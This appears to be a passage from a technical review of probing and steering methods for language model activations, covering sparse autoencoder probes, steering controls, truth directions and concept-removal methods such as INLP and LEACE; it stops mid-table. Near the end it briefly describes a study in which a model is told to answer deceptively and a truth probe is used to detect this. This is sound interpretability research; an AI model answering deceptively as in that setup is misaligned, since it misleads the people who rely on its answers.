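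In some conditions, SAE probes had the best validation score on up to 40 datasets, and on some datasets they also scored higher on the test set. Chance alone can produce many such wins. If SAE probes were truly worse by 0.01 AUC on every dataset, and each measured difference had a random error of 0.02, they would still score higher on about 35 of the 113 datasets.

SAE probes can also give real gains that are hard to predict. Suppose they raise AUC by 0.05 on a fifth of datasets and lower it by 0.02 on the rest. Compared with never using them, always choosing the better method would raise average AUC by 0.010, while using SAE probes on every dataset would lower it by 0.006. Choosing by validation scores, with a random error of 0.07 in the measured difference between methods, would raise it by only 0.001. An error of that size is realistic with forty labels, so researchers with the fewest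 labels, who most need help, are the least able to identify the datasets where SAE probes would help.

A success on a single dataset is therefore weak evidence, especially if the method was compared only with weak alternatives. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset. They used each feature's maximum strength over all tokens instead of its strength at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, and the share on which SAE probes outperformed ordinary ones rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they gave the ordinary probes a learned way to combine tokens, the share fell to 8.7%. More than half of the SAE probes' apparent successes had come from comparing a method that used all the tokens with methods that did not.

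### Tests where the true features are known

If a sparse probe fails on a real model, the concept may not be sparse, or the dictionary may be poor. Artificial data can separate these explanations. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 known feature directions, with about 34 active at a time. They included correlations and hierarchies among the features, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. They trained several types of SAE on 200 million of these activations and scored how well each SAE feature detected the true feature whose direction it matched best.

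The best type of SAE reached a mean F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the activations reached 0.974. Every true feature was a linear direction by construction, so a failure of the linear representation hypothesis can't explain the gap. Good reconstruction didn't guarantee good features, since the type that reconstructed the activations best was among the poorer detectors.

The comparison does not show that linear probes need few labels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used two million labelled activations, so even a feature active in 1 of every 2,000 would have had hundreds of positive examples. They also tuned each probe's threshold to maximise its F1, but counted an SAE feature as active whenever its strength was above zero. The SAEs had only 4,096 features for 16,384 true ones, which makes them more likely to combine several true features into one. The researchers chose this size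 because they think SAEs for real models are also too small.

The benchmark tests the quality of the dictionary, and a sparse probe needs more labels when the dictionary is poor.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports larger failures on artificial data where some features were much more common than others. Three of four SAE types recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%, though all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were common ones.

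The same team then trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.69 on a sparse probing benchmark, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries, some will track a concept even if the SAE has learned little about the model. A successful sparse probe is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the probe's features.

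### Where SAE features may still help

The main advantage of SAE probes is that a researcher can interpret them. An ordinary probe gives one direction, which may combine several cues, while an SAE probe gives a list of features that the researcher can examine separately. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the same feature had an AUC of about 0.99 on three news-classification tasks, apparently because it tracked the length of the text. They agree that interpretability is an advantage in principle, but in the cases they followed up, they found the same flaws in the data with an ordinary probe.

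Descriptions of features can also mislead. A language model described the text-length feature as "mathematical or programming notation". In the test for the phrase "living room", the feature that transferred best to French was described as being about scientific experiments, and the model that ranked the descriptions ranked it last.

One of the study's results seems to favour a single SAE feature over larger probes, but the feature did better only on sentences whose labels were in dispute. The dataset contained grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On these disputed sentences, the single feature agreed with the vote more often than either an ordinary probe or an SAE probe with 128 features. All three were about equally accurate on the full set, so the single feature must have done worse on the undisputed sentences.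 Any classifier that fits the given labels less closely will tend to look better where those labels are wrong.

Better dictionaries might improve these results. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beat earlier ones on a standard benchmark but only marginally on the 113 datasets. Gains reported for new dictionaries also may not carry over when a researcher has only forty labels, because many evaluations use far more. *AbsTopK* (2025) trained its probes on 4,000 examples per task, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used up to 2,000 per class.

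The clearest 2026 result in favour of SAEs is about steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at changing a model's behaviour. Its method first matches features to concepts by treating each feature as a probe and comparing its predictions with a labelled dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues also mention an earlier success with scarce labels, in which removing SAE features worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code. Both results are about controlling a model's behaviour, so SAE probes may still have no advantage as classifiers.

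SAEs may also be useful before a researcher has any labels, because an unexpected feature can suggest a concept that nobody thought to look for. None of the tests above measures this kind of discovery. However, the SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues missed the rare features, which is discouraging for finding rare concepts this way.

### Probes built from a few examples

A probe can also be sparse in the number of examples it depends on. Leask and Al Moubayed developed a way to rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations while keeping its performance on the task. These activations serve the same role as SAE features in a sparse probe, without requiring an SAE. A researcher can read the texts they came from.

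This is less surprising given the earlier formula for penalised logistic regression, which already writes the weight vector as a weighted sum of the training activations. Many of the terms are likely to be redundant when there are thousands of examples, but forty examples give at most forty terms, so there is less to simplify.

This form of sparsity does not depend on the choice of axes. If the activation space is rotated, the same ten texts with the same weights give the rotated direction. Leask and Al Moubayed report that their probes are also unaffected by other affine transformations, such as stretching and shifting the space. They used this property to study why a probe trained on one model can fail on a fine-tuned version of it. In some cases, the probe failed partly because fine-tuning had applied a simple transformation to part of the space, and the underlying structure had changed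 less than other methods suggested.

The method doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, because it starts from a trained probe. It also keeps that probe's mistakes. In the toy model, it could rewrite a probe that has learned the formatting cue as a sum of bulleted examples minus a sum of unbulleted ones, which might at least help a researcher notice the cue.

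## Testing a direction by adding it to the activations

The simplest way to test whether a model's output depends on a direction is to add the direction to the activations while the model runs. Researchers also call this steering.

### The intervention

At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + a·w

where w is a unit vector and a is the strength. The later layers then run as usual on h′. If w is the direction of a concept, a positive a should push the output towards the concept and a negative a should push it away.

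In the toy model, the margin equals the value along u, so adding one unit of w changes the margin by the cosine between w and u.

| Direction added | Change in the margin per unit |
|---|---|
| u | 1 |
| Mean difference | 0.78 |
| Discriminant | 0.45 |
| v, the formatting cue | 0 |

The discriminant is the better classifier, but it moves the output less than the mean difference does.

Researchers usually add a direction at the layer where they estimated it. They can add it at every token, only at the last token of the prompt, or from that token onwards as the model generates text. The right strength depends on the model, because activations are much longer in some models than in others. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, report typical lengths of about 10 at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and about 40,000 at one layer of Gemma-3-12B. They therefore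 set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length.

Whether a test detects an effect also depends on the outcome measure. Adding 0.1 along u raises the toy model's margin by 0.1 on every example but changes its answer on only 2.4% of them, so a study that counted changed answers on forty prompts could easily miss the effect. The margin is more sensitive, but it can change without affecting what the model writes, so it is best to report both measures.

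### What a change in the output proves

If adding a direction changes the output as expected, the direction can affect the output, but it may not do so on ordinary text. Suppose the toy model had a third axis, r, and its margin were the sum of the values along u and r. If the value along r were always zero on ordinary text, it would not affect the model's answers there. Adding one unit along r would still raise the margin by 1, as much as adding one unit along u.

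Successful steering also doesn't show that every part of the direction matters. The mean difference has a component of 0.62 along the formatting cue, but this component doesn't affect the margin, so the steering effect comes from the rest of the vector.

### Controls for any intervention test

The controls below apply to removing and swapping as well as adding. The first is to measure the effect on prompts whose labels were not used to fit the direction. If the researcher also tunes the strength, the final score should come from prompts that were not used for tuning.

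The second is to repeat the test with random directions of the same length. This comparison is easy to pass because in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and u has a standard deviation of only 1/64, so a direction with a cosine of 0.1 would outperform almost every random one. Mean differences computed from shuffled labels are a harder test because they tend to point along directions in which activations normally vary. Directions for unrelated concepts are another option.

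Vectors of equal length can also disturb the model by very different amounts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered Llama-3.1-8B while it wrote about everyday tasks. Random directions reduced the variety of its vocabulary to 90% of normal, while subtracting an SAE feature at about the same length reduced it to 27%. A direction that disrupts the model this much will probably change many outcomes, including the one under study.

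Researchers should therefore also compare directions at an equal side effect. Sadeghi and Becker measure the side effect as

K = the average of KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) over unrelated sentences

where p₀ and p₁ are the model's next-word probabilities without and with the addition. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. For small additions, K grows with the square of the strength. Suppose direction A raises the margin by 2 with K = 0.004, and direction B raises it by 1.5 with K = 0.001. Halving A's strength brings its K down to about 0.001 and its effect down to about 1, so B is the better steering direction. Equal K on unrelated text does not guarantee equal disruption on the task itself, which is a reason to report the equal-length comparison too.

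An experiment by Sadeghi and Becker shows how much this control can change a conclusion. They asked three models factual questions, allowed them to answer "I don't know", and added a direction for questions the model could not answer. Among wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently, the share that became "I don't know" rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. Random directions with the same K raised it by only 7, 9 and 1 points. Among confidently wrong answers, the share rose by only 5, 4 and 2 points.

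They also looked at wrong answers to questions that the model sometimes got right. Adding the direction corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these, while adding random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. These results, from only 33 to 71 such questions per model, don't show that the direction itself helped the model to recall facts.

Each random direction also needs the same search over layers and strengths as the candidate. If a candidate beats all of 99 random directions, the p-value is 1/100 = 0.01, because a useless candidate would have a 1% chance of ranking first. But if the researcher tries the candidate at ten layers and six strengths, reports the best of the 60 results, and tries each random direction only once, a useless candidate would come first with probability 60/159, or 38%, if the results were independent. Results at neighbouring layers and strengths are correlated, so the true figure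 would be lower, but could still be far above 1%.

Each random direction should be tested at all 60 settings and keep its best result. This is necessary even if the layer and strength are chosen on separate prompts, because any direction, even a random one, may by luck have a real effect at some layer, and the search would find it.

A dose-response curve shows the effect of adding the direction at several positive and negative strengths. Near zero, the effect should grow with the strength and reverse when the sign changes. Large additions can break this pattern by degrading the model's text, so each point on the curve needs a fluency check.

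Common fluency checks miss a lot of the damage from adding a direction. At one setting in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a detector for very short answers and repeated words flagged none of 96 completions. But only 12 of them had a normal range of vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without the added direction. The model's probability for the text was also a poor guide, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

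### Truth directions

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2024) provides some of the best-known evidence that one direction can be used both to read a model's activations and to steer the model. Marks and Tegmark collected simple true and false statements, such as statements about which country a city is in, and subtracted the mean activation on the false statements from the mean on the true ones in Llama-2 models. The resulting directions classified statements on topics outside the training data. They then asked the models to label statements as true or false. Adding a truth direction while a model processed a false statement made it more likely to call the statement true, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect on true statements.

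Logistic regression classified the statements about as well as the mean difference did, but adding its directions to the activations shifted the model's answers less.

### The best probe and the best steering direction

Comparing a probe with a mean difference shows which steers better, but the best direction could lie between them. Sadeghi and Becker therefore tested a whole family of directions:

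w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

As before, δ is the mean difference and Σ is the within-class covariance. Adding λI to Σ, where I is the identity matrix, raises the variance in every direction by λ. The resulting direction is a compromise between the discriminant (λ = 0) and the mean difference (very large λ). The study expresses λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the toy model, τ is 0.7.

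| λ in the toy model | Separation, in standard deviations | Change in the margin per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | 3.22 | 0.45 |
| τ | 3.13 | 0.63 |
| 10τ | 2.97 | 0.76 |
| Very large (mean difference) | 2.93 | 0.78 |

As λ grows, the direction predicts the label less well and steers better. With the two variances swapped, as in the earlier example, the discriminant would be better for both purposes, so this trade-off isn't inevitable. Finding out which end of the family steers better in a real model requires testing both.

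Sadeghi and Becker studied truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they measured the log-probability of the true answer to a question minus that of the most likely false answer. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and compared the probabilities of eight positive and eight negative words. They compared 14 directions at the same small K, which they fixed separately for each model and concept.

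The table gives ranges across the three models. The rows for matched texts come from a control in which the texts used to estimate the directions had the same form as the steering prompts.

| Result | Truthfulness | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Highest AUC | 0.96–0.97 | 0.97–0.98 |
| λ at which probing works best | 0.3τ–3τ | τ–3τ |
| λ at which steering works best | 32τ–316τ | 10τ–32τ |
| Steering effect at λ = τ, relative to the mean difference | 21–64% | 76–100% |
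| The same, with matched texts | 19–130% | 22–54% |
| Steering effect of the best direction, relative to the mean difference | 101–110% | 127–156% |
| The same, with matched texts | 104–187% | 99–131% |

For the last two rows, the researchers chose the best direction on one set of prompts and measured its effect on another.

In all six combinations of model and concept, steering worked best at a larger λ than probing did, and this remained true with matched texts. To see whether the pattern depended on the layer, the researchers repeated the test at ten depths, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The pattern held in all but one, an early layer of Llama where adding the truthfulness direction barely worked. The researchers counted the pattern as holding even if the best λ ranges for probing and steering overlapped, but the ranges were fully separate in 55 of the 59 cases.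 The 60 combinations come from only three models and two datasets, so the results are not independent.

Which direction steers best is much less certain. For sentiment, an intermediate direction initially seemed to steer 27 to 56% better than the mean difference. However, the researchers had estimated the directions from up to 120 words of each review but steered prompts containing only the first 24. With matched texts, the gain disappeared in two models and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The 187% figure for truthfulness in Gemma is also misleading, because removing an instruction from the prompt had cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19, which made the alternative look better.

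The results also changed when the researchers rotated activations towards a direction instead of adding it. The best λ was still larger for steering than for probing in the four cases where rotation reached the chosen K. But for truthfulness, intermediate directions now clearly outperformed the mean difference in Llama and Qwen. This comparison favoured the intermediate directions, because their rotation was stronger on the task prompts than on the unrelated text.

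Most of the main pattern follows from assuming that the output responds only to the part of the addition that lies along the mean difference. At λ = τ, the direction's cosine with the mean difference was at most 0.46, and the limit on K allowed it to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long, so it should steer much less well. Predictions based on this assumption correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or higher in every case. They were too low for Gemma and for sentiment, so the output must also respond to other components.

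This result is encouraging for a researcher with few labels, because the mean difference needs no covariance estimate and is a reasonable first choice for steering. But Sadeghi and Becker fitted their directions to 1,000 reviews or about 2,900 answers. In the earlier numerical example, ten labels per class gave a cosine of 0.45 with the true mean difference. If only the true component moves the output, that estimate must be 2.2 times as long as the true difference to have the same effect, and the extra length may increase the side effect.

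#### Transfer between models

Labels based on one model's behaviour may not exist for another, so it would be useful to transfer a direction between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map M from model A's activations to model B's, using 12,800 texts without concept labels. Moving A's activation by δ moves the predicted activation in B by Mδ, so Mδ is the transferred steering direction. Transferring a probe requires a second map, N, from B's activations to A's. Applying A's probe w to the mapped activations is the same as taking the dot product of B's activations with Nᵀw.

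Across twelve combinations of model pair and concept, the transferred probes achieved 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probe. The transferred mean differences had 44 to 93% of the steering effect of the target model's own mean difference. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the percentage for steering was lower than the percentage for the probe.

The comparison is only approximate. AUC has a ceiling of 1, which makes losses look small when both probes are very accurate. On a scale without a ceiling, the probes kept 65 to 79%, and the number of cases in their favour fell to nine. The maps also predicted activations less well on the concept texts than on ordinary text, so the maps may account for some of the lost steering. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

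### Ranking methods by detection and by steering

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detection and steering on many more concepts, using 500 taken from descriptions of SAE features. Each method got 144 labelled examples per concept, half of them positive. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was their harmonic mean, so a zero on any rating made the overall score zero. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions, and scored it on the other half.

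The table gives averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the best AUC on the training labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature whose description supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component of the positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
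| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

A method's detection score was a poor guide to how well it would steer. The mean difference and the probe were equally good at detection, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high on steering. The probe steered no better than the first principal component, which is a much worse detector. Using labels to select an SAE feature raised the detection AUC by 0.22 but did not improve steering.

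The detection scores are also less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples and the model under study wrote the negative ones, so authorship matched the label. Some of the directions may therefore partly represent GPT-4o-mini's style, which could have made them less effective for steering.

Asking the model to include the concept worked far better than adding any of these directions. This limits their practical value for controlling a model but doesn't affect their use for testing what its output depends on.

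### Directions that detect without controlling

In some studies, adding a direction that detects a concept almost perfectly has had no useful effect on the output, or the wrong one. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated real from invented with an AUC of 1.000, but the model still made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented entities. Adding the mean difference to the activations made the model refuse less often, when the researchers wanted it to refuse more.

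The study then built two directions from the model's output weights. One contrasted cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", with confident ones, and also separated real from invented entities. The other contrasted words that begin a refusal with words that begin an answer. The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, and the study treats this small value as a sign that detecting an invented entity and refusing to answer are separate in the model.

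Some of the study's results weaken that interpretation. At a high strength, the cautious-words direction cut invented answers from about 70% to about 40%, and the model refused no real questions. In a smaller test on 20 invented entities, this direction raised refusals from 60% to 85%, and the part of the refusal direction at right angles to it raised them to 80%. These results differ by only one answer, so they are no evidence that the refusal direction has more control. The mean difference therefore clearly failed, but not every direction that detected the concept did.

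The researchers also tried a mixture of the two directions, rotated 15 degrees from the first towards the second. On a harder set of questions, adding this mixture raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, and it caused one wrong refusal in 55 real questions. On this set, they compared it only with no intervention, so the improvement might not depend on the rotation.

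In the same study, one direction both detected and controlled the format of the model's output. The model normally put JSON, a data format, inside a code block. The researchers computed the direction by subtracting the output weights for the code-block marker from those for an opening brace. Adding it at six late layers removed the code block every time, while none of 100 random directions had any effect. But adding a direction that raises one token's score over another's is almost certain to change which of them the model writes, especially in late layers. The difference between the mean activations for the two formats was almost at right angles to the output-weight direction.

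Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested the realization effect, a concept from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risks after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of a share they hold, than after one they have settled. They used 756 pairs of prompts to compute the mean difference in Gemma-3-4B's activations between settled and open outcomes. On new pairs, the settled version scored higher along this direction 91% of the time.

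The model chose a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs with the direction added at layer 18. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs at four positive strengths and by 12 francs at the one negative strength. The median change was zero at every strength. If the direction controlled the bet, positive and negative strengths should have moved it in opposite ways.

The study is weaker evidence about whether the model uses the concept more generally. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model directly whether an outcome was settled or open, it was right only 52% of the time, so the steered task may have depended very little on the distinction. On this question, adding a similar direction raised the share of "settled" answers from 14% to 20%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 12%. They tested only one layer and token position, and they don't report a comparison with random directions or confidence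 intervals for the steering results.

### How strength can change the effect

A direction can have one effect at a low strength and a different one at a high strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied an SAE feature in Qwen3-1.7B that was most active on texts where the model says it is an AI without feelings. They added different multiples of the feature's direction while the model answered questions about itself. If the feature simply controlled these disclaimers, adding it should have kept them common and subtracting it should have made them rarer.

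| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

At +500, the model often replaced the disclaimer with musings about contemplation and introspection. Only 12 of the 96 completions at this setting had intact wording, so much of the change occurred in damaged text.

A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gives cleaner evidence. Subtracting it at a moderate strength cut the rate of disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share of answers in which the model called itself "we" from 6% to 100%. The variety of the model's vocabulary stayed at 98% of normal. The label based on the texts that most strongly activate the feature therefore described only part of its effect.

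Such switches may be uncommon. The researchers screened 50 features in Qwen and found no other convincing case. However, Qwen's text was usually already repetitive at the strengths that changed its style, which would have hidden a switch.

### What a null result can mean

If adding a direction changes nothing, the model may not use it, or the test may have used the wrong layer. Sadeghi and Becker's results for Llama show how much the choice of layer matters. The AUC is for the best direction in their family, and the steering effect is for the mean difference. The units of the steering effect differ between the two concepts.

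| Layer (of 32) | Truthfulness: AUC | Truthfulness: steering effect | Sentiment: AUC | Sentiment: steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

A researcher who tested truthfulness only at layer 28 would find a good probe but almost no steering effect, although a similar test at layer 10 works well. Perhaps too few layers remain after layer 28 for the model to use the information to choose its answer. Sentiment steering was strongest in late layers, so the weak effect isn't general to them. Each layer had its own limit on K, so the effects at different layers are only roughly comparable.

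The wrong strength can also hide an effect. A useful reference for choosing the strength is the gap between the class averages along the direction, which is 2 along u in the toy model. An addition much smaller than this gap may be too weak to change an answer, and one much larger may push the activation beyond its normal range. With few labels, the estimated direction may also be so noisy that only a fraction of the addition is useful.

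Another possibility is redundancy. Suppose a model stores a concept along two axes and its margin is the larger of the two values. If both values are 1, subtracting 2 along one axis leaves the margin at 1, while subtracting 2 along both lowers it to −1. Testing each axis separately would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found signs of this in Qwen. The model could still write instructions for everyday tasks when they subtracted any one of three features at a strength of 500. When they subtracted all three at that strength, it wrote text structured like a recipe, with meaningless codes in place of ingredients.

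The three directions together make a vector almost twice as long as any one of them, which could explain part of the difference. At roughly equal lengths, the codes appeared in 7 of 72 completions with the three features, 1 of 90 with a single feature, and 6 of 2,400 with random directions. In Llama, subtracting one feature did about as much damage as subtracting all three when the vectors had the same length, so the evidence for redundancy there is weak.

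The average effect can also be zero because large effects in opposite directions cancel out across prompts. Braun found that steering vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of test questions, which is a reason to look at the results prompt by prompt.

A null result is more convincing if the researcher has tried several layers, tokens and strengths, and if another direction changes the same outcome in the same set-up, which shows that the test could have detected an effect. The researcher should also report an upper limit on the effect's size. For example, if the model's answer changes on none of 100 independent prompts, the true rate of change could still be as high as 3%.

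## Testing a direction by removing it

Adding a direction shows that the output can respond to it, but not that it does so on ordinary text. Removing the direction tests this more directly, because if the model relies on the value along that direction, deleting the value should change the output. For example, removing the unused axis r from the previous section changes nothing on ordinary text, because its value there is always zero.

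### Four ways to remove a direction

The simplest method is projection, which replaces the activation h with

h′ = h − (w·h)w

where w is a unit vector. The value along w becomes zero, and everything at right angles to w stays the same.

In the toy model, the average margin is 2 higher for positive examples than for negative ones. The table gives the share of this gap that remains after removing each direction.

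| Direction removed | All examples | Cue and label agree | Cue and label disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean difference | 0% | −10% | 88% |
| Discriminant | 48% | 40% | 120% |
| v, the formatting cue | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Removing the discriminant, the best probe, leaves about half of the gap, even though u produces all of it. Removing the mean difference closes the gap completely, as removing u does. But 39% of the mean difference's squared length lies along the cue, so passing this test doesn't show that a direction is free of the cue.

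The examples where the cue and label disagree show that the direction is impure. After the removal, the margin equals 0.39u − 0.49v, so the output now depends negatively on the cue. In the usual mixture of examples, the two terms cancel on average. When the cue is wrong, they reinforce each other, and the model answers 99% of those examples correctly, up from 84% before the removal. Researchers should report such examples separately in removal tests too.

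Mean ablation sets the value along w to its average m instead of zero:

h′ = h − (w·h − m)w

The two methods give the same result in the toy model because its averages are zero. In a real model, the value along the direction might be 40 for a typical negative example and 42 for a typical positive one. Projection then moves the activation by about 41, roughly twenty times the gap between the classes, while mean ablation moves it by about 1. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) therefore treats the two as different doses of the same intervention. The average also depends on the mix of examples, so with ten positives and a thousand negatives, mean ablation gives every example a typical negative value.

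The goal of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is to remove everything a linear probe could use to predict the concept. It trains a linear classifier, removes its direction, trains another on what is left, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing. If the first classifier in the toy model is the discriminant, 48% of the margin gap remains after the first round. A second round removes the only dimension left, which sets the activation to zero and erases all other information along with the concept.

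Removing so much is unnecessary. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess, by any standard convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average activation. For two classes, projecting out the mean difference achieves this. LEACE, the method named in the title, achieves it with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by average squared distance. With two classes, its formula simplifies to

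h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ

where w is the discriminant direction, δ is the mean difference and μ is the overall average. LEACE thus reads the concept with the discriminant weights and subtracts it along the pattern that the concept makes. In the toy model, the average squared change is 2.27, against 2.41 for projecting out the mean difference. The two methods coincide if the activations have zero mean and uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, a special case that *MidSteer* (2026) proves.

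Traces of the concept can remain even when the class averages are equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that non-linear probes may still recover the concept, and that even a linear score can have an AUC other than 0.5. In the toy model, removing the mean difference makes the averages equal, but the disagreeing examples still lie far out on the correct side.

| Method | When it fits | Main drawback |
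|---|---|---|
| Projection | Zero is a normal value, as for an SAE feature that is usually inactive | Can push activations outside their normal range |
| Mean ablation | The average is far from zero | The result depends on which examples set the average |
| INLP | Comparison with older studies | Often removes hundreds of directions |
| LEACE | The researcher wants to remove every linear trace of the concept | Needs a covariance estimate |

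A researcher can estimate the covariance from unlabelled text, but having few labels limits how well they can estimate δ. All four methods depend on δ in some form.

### Completeness and selectivity

A removal is complete if the concept is gone and selective if everything else is intact. Setting the whole activation to zero, for example, is complete but not selective. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different measure, which compares real and random labels.

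In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used removal to test which grammatical properties a model relies on. They applied INLP to the final layer of BERT, an early Google model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. In the experiment below, accuracy started at 94% because the input included the word BERT had to predict.

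| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 94% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 92% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could tell where phrases start with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Removing part of speech reduced it by 32 points, far more than removing random directions did. Accuracy dropped mainly on function words. In a harder version of the test, where the word was hidden, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

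The last row is much weaker evidence. INLP deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and deleting 738 random directions did almost as much harm.

To check selectivity, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct property labels as an extra input and retrained its output layer. If the removal had deleted only the property, accuracy should have recovered. For part of speech, it rose to 97%, but for grammatical relations it reached only 74%, so the removal must have deleted other information. The check is lenient, because the extra input and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even without a removal.

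A less selective removal method can change the conclusion. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 tags. INLP removed 360 directions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still beat guessing. LEACE removed 17 directions. Removal did the most harm at layer 6 with INLP, but at layer 11 with LEACE. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random removals did more harm than INLP in two of three cases. This never happened with LEACE or with mean projection, which removes the differences between class averages. LEACE and mean projection gave very similar results, and the study recommends starting with mean projection because it takes less compute.

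In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring completeness and selectivity directly, with validation probes trained on separate data. The model's task was to choose the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". The intervention targeted the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and was meant to leave the number of the noun nearer the verb ("keys") unchanged. A removal scores 1 for completeness if the validation probe gives singular and plural a probability of 50% each. It scores 1 for selectivity if the probe's prediction for the other noun doesn't change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores.

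| Method, in BERT's final layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE, which searches for a small set of directions to remove | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep, which replaces the value with its opposite | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM, which follows the gradient of a non-linear probe towards the opposite value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but moves the activation to the other side of each classifier's boundary instead of deleting the value. Canby and colleagues conclude that replacing a value is far more reliable than deleting it.

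The completeness scores may understate how well removal works, though. The validation probes were never trained on activations without a grammatical number, and Canby and colleagues suspect this explains much of the poor result. Removal also gets a full score only if the probe predicts 50% on every example. Suppose a probe predicted "90% singular" on half of the examples and "90% plural" on the rest, regardless of the subject. The probe would then be getting no information about the subject from the activations, but the removal would score only 0.2. A fairer check is to train a new probe on the altered activations and test whether it does better than guessing on held-out examples.

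The study also did not test LEACE or mean projection, and it covered one small model and two yes-or-no properties. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but its main comparison covered only methods that replace a value.

### A truth probe split into features

Removing a direction may have an effect even if only part of the direction matters. In the experiment outlined in the first section, Tiwari and colleagues tried to find that part by splitting a truth probe into SAE features. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively, and ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's True/False margin was to them. The top 16, 50, 100 and 200 features of the two rankings overlapped by only 11 to 14%, though this is far more than chance.

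Removing the shared features, which ranked high on both lists, flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for probe-only features and 1% for random ones. A second set of experiments compared more ways of choosing features, using five runs of 600 statements each.

| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | Not reported |
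| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
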